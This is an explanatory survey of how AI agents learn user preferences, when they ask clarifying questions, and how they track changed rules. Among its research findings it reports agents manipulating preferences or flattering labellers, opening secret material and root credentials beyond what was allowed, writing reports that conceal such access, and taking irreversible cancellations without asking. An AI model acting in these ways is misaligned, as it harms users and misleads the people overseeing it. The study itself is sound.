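At her usual airport, both functions value the tight connection at 8, so both predict with the same probability that she will book it. A thousand more bookings there wouldn't show which function is right. This doesn't matter while she keeps using that airport, because an agent with the wrong function would still book the right flight. But suppose she has to change planes at an airport where she would miss half of all tight connections. If she hates missing flights, she is better off with the long layover, and an agent using the other function will book the wrong flight.

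*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues such ambiguities. An ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same result in the intended use. Some are harmless in any environment. For example, adding 3 points for arriving in Singapore and subtracting 3 for leaving doesn't change the total for any trip that passes through (ignoring any discount on later rewards), so the best route stays the best. Moving reward between the possible outcomes of a flight, as in the table, is harmless only while the probabilities of those outcomes stay the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the probabilities change, a reward function that fitted the old environment perfectly can assign any value to the affected actions.

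Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, this one can be remedied in practice by collecting different evidence. The agent could watch the traveller at several airports, or ask her to compare making a connection with missing one, though someone has to think of asking before she reaches the new airport. Skalse and colleagues show that enough comparisons between short stretches of behaviour determine the reward for everything that can happen, provided that people make errors in the way the Boltzmann model predicts. The errors are useful because, without them, the traveller's answers would show that she prefers making the connection but not how strongly, which the agent needs to know to weigh a 50% risk.

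### Small errors in the model of human choice

These remedies depend on the right model of how people choose, and the standard models are wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that most of them assume people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, although psychologists have plenty of evidence against both.

A modest error in the model can have a large effect. Suppose another traveller values making a tight connection at 10 and turns it down for a layover worth 5, although she has only a 10% risk of missing it. Let m be the value she puts on missing it. An agent that assumes she weighs the risk correctly and always picks the better option will calculate

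0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × m < 5, so m < −40

But if she treats a 10% risk as though it were 20%, the calculation should be

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × m < 5, so m < −15

The agent concludes that a missed connection costs her more than 40, when the true figure could be as low as 16, so it may spend far too much of her money to avoid one.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward function is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". These theorems show that such errors are possible, but not how often they occur. *Partial Identifiability* also reports a 2021 experimental study in which Chan and colleagues found large errors that shrank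 as the model of choice became more accurate, so better psychology helps. An agent could also try to learn the model of choice from data, but Shah and colleagues ran into serious practical difficulties with this in 2019. Freedman and colleagues found that a wrong assumption about which options a person had could be catastrophic in some cases.

### What people believe about the agent

When people compare two examples of an agent's work, they may be judging the agent's ability as well as the work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train agents on such comparisons, made by people called labellers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. A labeller who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff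 road. If the car drives worse than she thinks, her choice will train it to take a road where it is likely to fall off the cliff.

Dandekar and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula but score each action by how well things would go if the agent then behaved as the labeller imagines. Ideally, the labeller would imagine the best behaviour that training on her answers could produce, which is usually imperfect. They prove that if she misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. At γ = 0.99 this bound is 100δ, so the guarantee is weak.

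Researchers tested whether beliefs affect preferences in an online study of 259 people. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the no-video group. The researchers excluded 113 participants in quality checks, analysed 46 per group, and counted only answers given with extreme confidence. The result is modest evidence, from a single task, that beliefs affect preferences.

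They also trained agents that sometimes moved at random in a grid world with cliffs, using simulated labellers who assumed various rates of random movement. At three of the four true rates, the agents did best when the labellers assumed the correct rate. At the fourth, 10%, the agents did better when the labellers assumed perfect control.

A traveller who rejects a trip on two separate tickets may dislike such trips, or she may doubt that her AI travel agent could rebook her if the first flight were late. If the agent assumes a fixed dislike, it will keep avoiding separate tickets even after it becomes good at rebooking. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about an agent's known limitations and showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of questions. This should help if the information is accurate, but a demonstration that makes the agent look better than it is would presumably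 distort the answers too.

### Preferences that the agent can change

So far we have assumed that there is a single reward function for the agent to find. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Her preferences are clear on both occasions, but the assistant still has to decide which request to follow.

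The usual mathematical model of an agent's environment has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ (theta) for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. An agent's score over H steps is then

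Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), for t = 0 to H − 1

where s_t is the state at step t and a_t is the action. Somebody has to choose which θ to use at each step.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, he rates being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the next one at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state. The best thing for the system to do depends on whose ratings it counts:

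| Preferences that count | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's initial ones | Leaves him alone if he starts in his natural state, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| His current ones at each step | Shows him conspiracies whenever there are more than two steps, because the later gains outweigh the first loss |
| His final ones | Shows him conspiracies, even if there is only one step |

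Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems make this choice implicitly. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to counting current preferences. Standard RLHF for language models is closer to counting final preferences, because labellers judge an answer after reading it, so an answer that flatters or misleads them may score well. Developers who learn a person's reward function before training an agent on it count initial preferences.

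An agent that sticks to a person's initial preferences gains nothing directly by changing them, but it can still harm the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. The agent would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. Making the agent plan only one step ahead doesn't reliably help either. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks immediately, and a system has to look further ahead to detect that it reduces users' trust.

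They compare eight objectives, and each one either encourages influence that people may not want or makes the agent too cautious to be useful. Their most careful proposal lets the agent act only if every version of the person that could arise would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing, so in Bob's case the agent does nothing.

The examples are very simple, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows all the reward functions and how they change. Better inference therefore wouldn't remove the difficulty, which makes it more serious. If Bob were a reluctant piano student and the system were encouraging him to practise, the same numbers might describe a good teacher, so we can't judge the system from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes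 change.

An agent that learns from behaviour can also distort that evidence by influencing the person. If a travel agent upgrades a customer to business class a few times, she may stop tolerating economy. Her later bookings will correctly show that she prefers business class, but they won't show that the agent caused the preference or whether she is glad of it.

### Are preferences the right target?

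*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an AI assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than satisfy an individual's preferences, just as a system with a narrower job should meet the standards of that job. Preferences are still useful as evidence of what those standards require. When labellers prefer a harmless answer, an agent learns something about what harmlessness requires, but their preference does not reveal a "true reward function" in anyone's head.

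This would settle Bob's case without choosing between his earlier and later selves, because a good assistant doesn't turn people into conspiracy theorists to improve its ratings. A good travel agent mentions a very long layover before selling a nonrefundable ticket, even without knowing how much the customer minds layovers. These standards resemble the implied terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say make incomplete contracts workable.

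Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a different reason to be wary of agents that maximise a score for outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of this type will tend to cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. A coding agent that acted at random on an energy company's software would struggle to get any change accepted, but a superhumanly capable agent maximising its score on outages and tests could do enormous damage. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount makes it valuable as well as safe.

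Their theorems concern an ideal maximiser whose objective never changes, so they don't rule out an agent that keeps correcting its estimate of what people want. They also distinguish objectives that score outcomes from objectives that evaluate actions directly. Many standards for a role, such as not deceiving a customer, apply to actions, but the theorems aren't an argument for those standards.

Role norms don't fully determine what an agent should do. A good travel agent respects its customers' tastes, so it still has to find out whether a particular customer prefers direct flights. People may also disagree about what a role requires, such as whether a good assistant would hold Alice to her diet or order her the fast food. And if an agent learns the norms from people's judgements, those judgements are subject to the same ambiguities and mistaken beliefs about the agent as before.

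## When should an agent guess a preference, and when should it ask?

An agent that needs to know whether a customer prefers direct flights can guess from her past choices or ask her. Guessing takes none of her time, but the agent may be wrong. Asking interrupts her, and she may not know the answer or may lack the authority to give it.

### Learning from edits, conversations and past choices

If someone asks an agent to draft an email and then shortens the draft, her edit is evidence of a preference she never stated. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) introduced CIPHER, a method that infers the preference behind such edits and uses it in later drafts, without retraining the language model. CIPHER outperformed the methods it was compared with on two interactive tasks. But GPT-4 simulated the user in both, so the results don't show how well CIPHER works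 with real people, who may leave a sentence they dislike because fixing it is too much trouble. An edit can also have several explanations. She may like short emails in general, or she may have shortened this one because the recipient is busy.

An agent can make its guesses easier to check by writing them down. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that talks to the user and turns the conversation into a short list of plain-language rules. CLIPR monitors the accuracy of its decisions and consults the user again if accuracy drops unexpectedly. It revises a rule only if doing so doesn't reduce accuracy on situations it has already handled.

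On three datasets of ambiguous situations, CLIPR matched or beat the alternatives. It needed up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than a method that collects feedback continually, and rules that one model had learned worked unchanged in others. It also did better than the alternatives in a study with 30 people, who found it less effort than giving continual feedback. But the condition on revisions could cause trouble when someone changes her mind, because her old decisions would count against the new rule.

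In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, past choices were a slightly better guide than written instructions. The 267 participants made 13 choices, wrote instructions for an AI, and then made 13 more choices for the AI to predict. The AI predicted 74% of the later choices correctly from the earlier choices and 71% from the instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as neither was an easy choice. But an AI that knew nothing about the person predicted 65% correctly, so neither past choices nor instructions improved its predictions by much.

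The instructions did worse mainly because people struggled to put their preferences into words. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, an AI that followed them predicted 73% of later choices. People also couldn't tell which method worked better for them. Past choices worked better for 46% of participants and written instructions for 28%. Among participants for whom one method worked better, 56% picked that method, not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing.

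When a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, an agent that had both followed the instructions 67% of the time if it ran on Claude Opus 4.5, but only 49% if it ran on GPT-5.4. A traveller who asks for the cheapest flight but has always paid extra for a direct one might therefore get different bookings from different models. An agent could also respond to such a conflict by asking the person which they prefer.

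### What an answer is worth

Suppose an agent is 70% sure that a traveller would accept a layover. A right guess is worth 10 to her. If the ticket is nonrefundable, a wrong guess costs her 20, so acting on the guess is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If the agent asked and she gave a reliable answer, it would always book the right flight, which is worth 10. The answer therefore adds 9. Decision theorists call this the value of information. If she can cancel the ticket for a small fee, a wrong guess costs only 1, and the answer adds much less:

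| Ticket | A wrong guess costs | Acting on the guess is worth | An answer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonrefundable | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| Refundable | 1 | 6.7 | 3.3 |

An agent should ask when the answer is worth more to the user than avoiding the interruption. If the traveller values avoiding an interruption at 5, the agent should ask before buying the nonrefundable ticket but buy the refundable one without asking, even though it is equally unsure of her preference in both cases.

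If p is the probability that the guess is right, G the gain from a right guess and L the loss from a wrong one, an answer adds (1 − p)(G + L), as long as acting on the guess is better than doing nothing. With p = 0.7, G = 10 and L = 30, acting on the guess would be worth −2, so the agent would do nothing without an answer, and an answer would add the full 10.

Real answers aren't perfectly reliable. If the traveller misunderstands the question one time in ten, whatever her preference, a nonrefundable booking based on her answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the answer adds 6 instead of 9. If only one flight arrives in time for her meeting, asking about layovers adds nothing, because the agent would book that flight whatever she said.

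The calculation also depends on the agent's confidence being accurate. Suppose the agent is 95% sure when it should be 70% sure. It will value the nonrefundable booking at 8.5 and conclude that asking would add only 1.5, which is less than the 5 lost by asking, so it will book without asking. The booking is really worth 1, whereas asking would have been worth 10 − 5 = 5. Overconfidence therefore leaves the traveller 4 worse off on average, and the agent can't detect this from its own calculation.

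### When an answer is useful more than once

So far the agent has had one decision to make. Suppose it will book three similar trips with refundable tickets. One answer would now improve all three bookings and add 3 × 3.3 = 9.9, so a question that costs 5 seems worthwhile. But the agent may have a cheaper way to learn. If the traveller reliably complains about an unwanted layover, the agent can book the first trip on a guess and learn from her reaction:

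| Ticket | Ask first | Guess first and watch her reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable | 30 − 5 = 25 | 6.7 + 10 + 10 = 26.7 |
| Nonrefundable | 30 − 5 = 25 | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |

The agent should guess first if the tickets are refundable and ask first if they aren't. To decide, it has to compare asking, watching and acting, because each affects what it will know later. An assistance game is a formal model of this situation. A person and an agent share one reward function, but only the person knows it, and the agent has to choose actions that serve it while learning what it is. The original version is called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In the Bayesian reward inference described earlier, the agent learns from what a person does, whereas in an assistance game the person can also choose her actions to teach the agent. For example, she might correct a minor mistake she would otherwise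 have ignored.

The seminar organiser in DoubleAgents decided about Zoom talks only when his agent asked him. He doesn't fit the basic model, which assumes that users already know what they want.

Finding the best strategy in a realistic assistance game is also very hard, because the agent has to consider every preference the person might have, every question it could ask and every reply she might give. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that calculating the expected information from even one question takes too much computation when users can want almost anything and answer in their own words. Recent work therefore trains language models to produce useful questions without doing the full calculation. As in an assistance game, the resulting systems have a hidden goal and a choice between asking and acting, but they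 are not full assistance games because the simulated users who answer the questions don't learn how to teach the agent.

### Training agents to ask useful questions

Deng and colleagues add a second, small language model, called a clarifier, to the agent. After each tool call, the clarifier decides whether to put a question to the user. They train it with a reward that measures how much the exchange helps the model to predict the user's true goal. Let G* be that goal, written as a text of L tokens (words or parts of words), x the conversation so far, Q the question and A the answer:

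R = [log P(G* | x, Q, A) − log P(G* | x)] / L

The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal more probable and zero if the clarifier doesn't ask. The simulated user reveals information only in response to specific, relevant questions. If it described the whole goal in reply to "Can you tell me more?", the clarifier would learn to ask only that question.

They trained the clarifier on the retail half of τ-bench and tested it on both halves, with vague user requests. Success rose from 15.4% without a clarifier to 17.8% with the trained one, which asked 1.3 questions per task. An untrained clarifier asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly lowered success, to 14.9%. Across five different agents, the gain averaged 3.7% for only 0.3 extra steps. Most tasks still failed, however, and on the airline half, the rise from 14.3% to 17.3% amounts to one or two of the 50 tasks.

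Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use separate rewards for how to ask and when to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, scores each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the correct answer. If the reply raises it from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, the score is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. A second reward covers the decision to ask:

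| | The agent asks | The agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| The request is ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| The request is clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,952 questions about financial tables. Some were ambiguous, such as a request for a company's operating loss when the table covers two years. Before training, when a prompt let the model choose whether to ask for clarification, it did so for 41.0% of clear questions but only 32.9% of ambiguous ones. After training, it asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous questions and 26.0% of clear ones.

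Most questions from users are clear. In this dataset, only 16% are ambiguous. If the test questions have the same mix, the trained model asks for clarification on ambiguous questions that make up about 14% of the total (0.16 × 87.3%) and on clear questions that make up about 22% (0.84 × 26.0%). Around three in five of its interruptions would then be unnecessary, even though its rates look good.

Neither method's reward for a question accounts for how bad it would be to get the task wrong. A reply about the traveller's favourite seat and one about nonrefundable tickets could reveal the same amount of information, but a mistake about the ticket would be far worse for her. Both methods also need training examples for which the user's true goal or the correct answer is known.

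Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead studied which missing information makes a task fail. They had GPT-5 rewrite software bug reports without details such as the error message, and gave 700 of the rewritten reports to a coding agent. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7% with the rewritten ones. Missing error information appeared to do the most harm, but the differences between types of information were too uncertain to rank them firmly.

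They also studied which questions users can answer. A user can usually say what URL appears in an error message, but probably not which internal logic failed. They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask relevant, answerable questions. The coding agent fixed 36.8% of the bugs with either CLARITI's or GPT-5's questions, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per bug and GPT-5 asked 5.1. Asking more questions often didn't help and sometimes made results worse, because the irrelevant answers interfered with the agent's work.

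GPT-5 also simulated the user, with access to the full bug report. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the report contained the answer, but a real user may know more or less than the report contains.

### How often agents ask

Agents without this special training differ greatly in how often they ask. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete tasks by deleting one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing tests, which covered office work, code repair and software tool use. They ran agents on each incomplete task to see whether the deletion mattered, and divided the tasks into those the agents always failed, those with varying outcomes and those where the agents reliably filled the gap themselves. They then gave five models a tool for asking a simulated user about the missing information.

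GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of its attempts at the tool-use tasks and 81% of its attempts at the code-repair tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 50% and 0%. Asking often helped. When the tool-use instructions were incomplete, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of tasks without the question tool and 78% with it. With full instructions, it reached 100%. But frequent questions aren't always necessary. On code repair, GPT-5.2 went from 69% to 91% with questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 79% without them and gained nothing from asking.

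A language model reviewed the conversations and judged that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything. Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 8%, but it asked too few questions in 31%. The companies have since released newer models, so these differences in style may not apply to current versions.

Agents also consider, to some extent, how much a question would inconvenience the user. Pu and colleagues added a note about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions. When the note described a supervisor waiting to answer questions, the model asked 266 questions in 300 attempts, and its average score for partial progress was 25.6 points higher than when it had no one to ask. When the note described a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, the model asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The additional 142 questions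 therefore added 8.9 points. Whether that gain justifies the interruptions depends on how valuable the user's time is, which the study doesn't try to measure.

How often the models asked also depended on what information was missing. They asked 0.99 questions per attempt when the missing information was essential and the user was the waiting supervisor, and 0.22 when its absence was harmless and the user was the busy executive. This is roughly how often they would ask if they weighed the value of the information, although they probably didn't calculate it.

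Agents sometimes notice a problem only after it is too late to ask. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a traveller who tells an agent to cancel her flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, finds no suitable seat, and reports that it couldn't rebook. It could have prevented this by asking her before it cancelled, but asking afterwards can't restore her original seat.

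To measure such failures, Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair, but a small change in the other means it should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not consistently better at holding back when they should, so improving general capability may not solve the problem.

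### Prohibitions that nobody mentioned

An agent can ask about a gap in its instructions only if it notices one, and some gaps are much easier to notice than others. For *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version gave full instructions, and in each of the other six, either the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) were ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four harnesses, the programs that give a model its information and carry out its tool calls, for a total of 20,160 runs.

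With full instructions, agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and obeyed the constraints in 98.7%. The incomplete versions produced very different failures:

| What was wrong | Agent asked (%) | Completed the task (%) | Obeyed the constraints (%) | Did both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2 | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 31.8 | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7 | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
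| Context missing | 15.6 | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8 | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 4.9 | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Unclear goals mostly stopped agents from finishing. When constraints were ambiguous or missing, completion fell by an average of only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance fell by 73.0 points. Someone who saw only the finished work might not notice anything wrong. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote identical reports on access logs whether or not it had opened secret material while working.

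Huang and colleagues removed the constraints from the agents' instructions but still scored the agents against them, so the 4.7% in the last row doesn't mean that agents ignored their instructions. They also deliberately supplied tools that gave access to protected information. A careful person might have avoided some of the violations without a rule. In a task to create a storage bucket, for instance, agents read a packet of root credentials, which normally give complete control of an account. In other cases, a new employee with the same instructions might well have made the same mistake. The result is therefore evidence about what happens when a principal forgets to state a prohibition, but it is little evidence about how well agents obey stated ones.

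Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. Let C be 1 if the agent asked a question in a run and 0 if it didn't, and let J be 1 if it completed the task within the constraints and 0 otherwise. F is the average result of the same model and harness in three runs of the same task with full instructions. The estimated result is

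(1 − C) · J + C · F

A run in which the agent asks nothing keeps its actual result, while a run in which it asks a question gets the result that full instructions would have produced on average. This scoring assumes that any question, however narrow, gets the agent all the missing information, and that the agent then performs as well as if it had started with it. The scoring also erases any violation the agent committed before asking. All of this makes the questions look more useful than they would probably be.

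Even so, most violations remain in the estimate. When the goal is missing, the share of runs that meet every requirement rises from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the constraints are missing, it rises from 0% to 3.2%, and compliance rises from 4.7% to 9.4%. The gains are small when constraints are missing because agents asked a question in only 4.9% of those runs. About 65% of the runs that asked would have succeeded with full instructions, which works out to 3.2% of all runs with missing constraints.

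How often an agent asks depends partly on its harness. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs with the NullClaw harness and 3.0% with OpenClaw. Developers could therefore probably get agents to ask more often without retraining them, but the extra questions would help only if they were about the right things.

Huang and colleagues didn't test why agents ask about missing goals so much more often than about missing prohibitions, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely one is that an agent gets stuck when it doesn't know what to produce, which signals that something is missing, whereas an agent that doesn't know a file is off limits can open it, use what it finds and finish the job. A closer look at one combination of model and harness fits this explanation. The agent failed to take the final action in 71.7% of runs with a missing goal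 but in only 2.9% of runs with missing constraints, and it exposed sensitive data in 95.0% of the runs with missing constraints.

Pu and colleagues' results are also consistent with this. They too removed what they call constraints, but these were mostly details such as a budget or what counts as a "top" customer. Agents could recover much of the lost performance by asking. On tool-use tasks with a missing constraint, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 36.7% to 77.5% once it could ask questions. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Pu and colleagues gave the agent a tool for asking. But an agent is more likely to notice a missing detail when it needs that detail to do the work.

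Agents may also treat access to a tool as a sign that they are allowed to use it. This is often reasonable, since an employer who gives someone a key usually expects her to use it, but Huang and colleagues warn developers against building agents on that assumption.

An agent will see value in asking about a prohibition only if it considers that one might exist. Suppose that opening a file is worth 10 if it is allowed and −500 if it isn't, and that the agent sees a 1% chance of a prohibition. Opening the file without asking has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9. Asking first and opening the file only if it is allowed has an expected value of 9.9, so the value of the information is 5. An agent that never considers a prohibition will value opening the file at 10 and asking at zero, however much harm opening it would do.

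When users have little time to write instructions, Huang and colleagues advise them to state first what the agent may access and change, then the result they want, and then the inputs. They haven't tested this advice, but the order makes sense because an agent is more likely to ask about a missing goal than about missing limits on what it may access or change.

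## How does an agent keep up when the rules change?

When a law or company rule changes, somebody has to update the agent's behaviour to match the official text. This takes six steps: noticing the change; establishing where it comes from, when it starts and where it applies; interpreting it; translating it into instructions or software checks; testing the agent on old and new cases; and retiring the old rule. A mistake at any step can leave the agent following an expired rule or one that never existed.

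### New dates for high-risk AI in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places demanding duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) gives the new date for credit-scoring systems as 2 December 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) also reports a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

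| High-risk system | Date in the original Act | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In autumn 2026, an agent relying on the original Act would have wrongly told a bank that its credit-scoring system already had to comply. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, so even an agent with rules from early July could have been wrong by August. The agent wouldn't find the mistake by rereading the Act as first published, because the EU publishes amendments as separate laws. It has to look for later laws that amend the Act, or use an up-to-date consolidated version.

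An agent also has to check whether a text is binding. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 17 official texts about AI for *BABELSAFE*, a safety test in 13 language settings. They warn that the collection mixes enacted laws with drafts, guidelines and policy frameworks. The American texts, for example, are a voluntary risk-management framework and an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. An agent that searched government websites for AI rules could easily mistake either for current law.

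One law can also set several dates. According to The National Law Review, the Omnibus adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, a year before the new credit-scoring date. An agent that summarised the Omnibus only as a postponement would miss the bans.

An agent can extract these dates, and anyone can check them against the text, but deciding whether a particular product is high-risk takes judgement. Huyut points out that a bank's customer-service agent isn't itself a high-risk system, because the Act's banking entry covers creditworthiness assessment and credit scoring. But if the bank has the agent ask loan applicants about their income and summarise the answers for the lending team, somebody has to decide whether the summaries only prepare the lending decision or help to make it, because the Act, as adopted, exempts some systems that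 only do preparatory work. An agent can find the relevant provisions and set out the facts it has, but the answer depends on how the lending team uses the summaries, which the agent can't learn from a legal text.

### How reliably models interpret rules

Models are fairly good at extracting rules from legal texts. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 extract rules from their 17 sources, article by article. Legal professionals checked ten samples per language and rated them 4.4 out of 5 on average for preserving the original meaning. When the researchers repeated the extraction five times in each of five languages, 98.6% of the rules kept their meaning on average, according to two other language models.

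Applying rules to cases is harder. Huyut tested four medium-sized models as customer-service agents in a simulated bank, with a manual that paraphrases EU law on matters such as credit, payments and money laundering. When the models didn't have to search for the relevant part of the manual, they handled at least 93% of cases correctly in seven of 11 groups of rules. They almost never took steps in the wrong order, such as disclosing a balance before checking a customer's identity. But they handled only 67% to 71% of cases correctly when customers wanted to withdraw from a credit agreement. The manual allows withdrawal for 14 days, counted from the day after signing, and the models had to work out from calendar dates how many days had passed. Huyut had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and stronger models may count better.

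A stronger model still made factual mistakes in a different test. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether actions by customer-service agents complied with particular policy clauses, and compared its answers with those of a hand-written checking program. The two disagreed on 77 of 159 actions. In 30 of these, the model made a factual error, such as deciding that a booking made 23 hours earlier was outside a 24-hour cancellation window. In another 43, the two interpreted the policy differently, and 24 of those depended on whether one "yes" from a customer can approve several changes. The program was wrong in three, and one remained unresolved. The sample deliberately included many violations, so the model would probably disagree with the program less often in ordinary use.

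These tests mostly use company-style manuals or single rules, so they provide little evidence that a model could interpret a whole statute as a lawyer would. More capable models should make fewer mistakes about dates and facts, but they won't necessarily settle the disagreements about meaning, because some clauses support more than one answer.

### Cao's audit of two policies

Cao measured how much such clauses matter in the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service test. The audit checked whether each clause covers the situation, deals with edge cases and combines clearly with other clauses, and whether it relies on unstated assumptions. It found 17 ambiguities, 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. Cao then examined 1,968 runs, in which GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted 164 tasks four times. Cao counted a task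 as affected if an agent's failure depended on an ambiguous clause and a competent person could have defended the same decision.

Five of the ambiguities affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. The models succeeded in 37% of runs on those tasks and 51% on the other airline tasks. Most of the difference came from GPT-5, whose success rate dropped from 64.5% on the other tasks to 32.1% on the affected ones. The other two models' rates dropped by about five percentage points each. Cao argues that if the affected tasks were just harder, the strongest model's rate should have dropped least. Results on the affected tasks also varied more across repeated runs of the same task.

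In one run, GPT-5 read the compensation clause as requiring a change or cancellation, so it changed a customer's flights and then issued a $150 certificate. The answer key also required a $150 certificate, but the run failed because the flights should have stayed the same.

Ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole 14-point gap. Seven tasks are a small sample, and Cao confirmed ambiguities only on tasks that agents had failed at least once, which lowers the average for the affected group. In seven of Kimi's eight runs on the two compensation tasks, the agent also broke down for technical reasons, mostly repeated tool errors.

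No retail task was affected, because the shop's software closed both gaps. Its tools contain 32 checks on what an agent submits, compared with 18 in the airline's tools. Modifying an order also removes its "pending" status, which the tools require for any further change. An airline reservation keeps its status, so an agent can upgrade the cabin and then change the flights, or cancel a booking and make a new one. The airline's policy is unclear on whether these combinations are acceptable. Its rules would also be harder to build into software. A shop's tool only has to check an order's status, but the airline's compensation rule combines several conditions.

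Cao covers only two domains, and the airline has both complicated rules and weak checks, so Cao can't separate their effects. A better test would change only one of these factors, either by adding checks to the airline's tools or by simplifying its policy.

### Case-by-case repairs

The next version, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven affected ones, but left the wording of both policies unchanged. In tasks involving the clause about basic economy tickets, it rewrote the simulated customers' instructions. In one task the customer now asks to upgrade first and then change flights, and the agent should agree. In another the customer refuses any upgrade, and the agent should turn down the flight change.

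Cao criticises these opposite answers, but both are compatible with Cao's proposed rule that an agent shouldn't suggest an upgrade as a way around the restriction unless the customer explicitly asks for one. Stating this rule in the policy would have taken one sentence and covered both tasks and any future ones. Without it, the policy still doesn't specify whether an agent should suggest an upgrade to a customer who would happily pay for one but hasn't thought of it.

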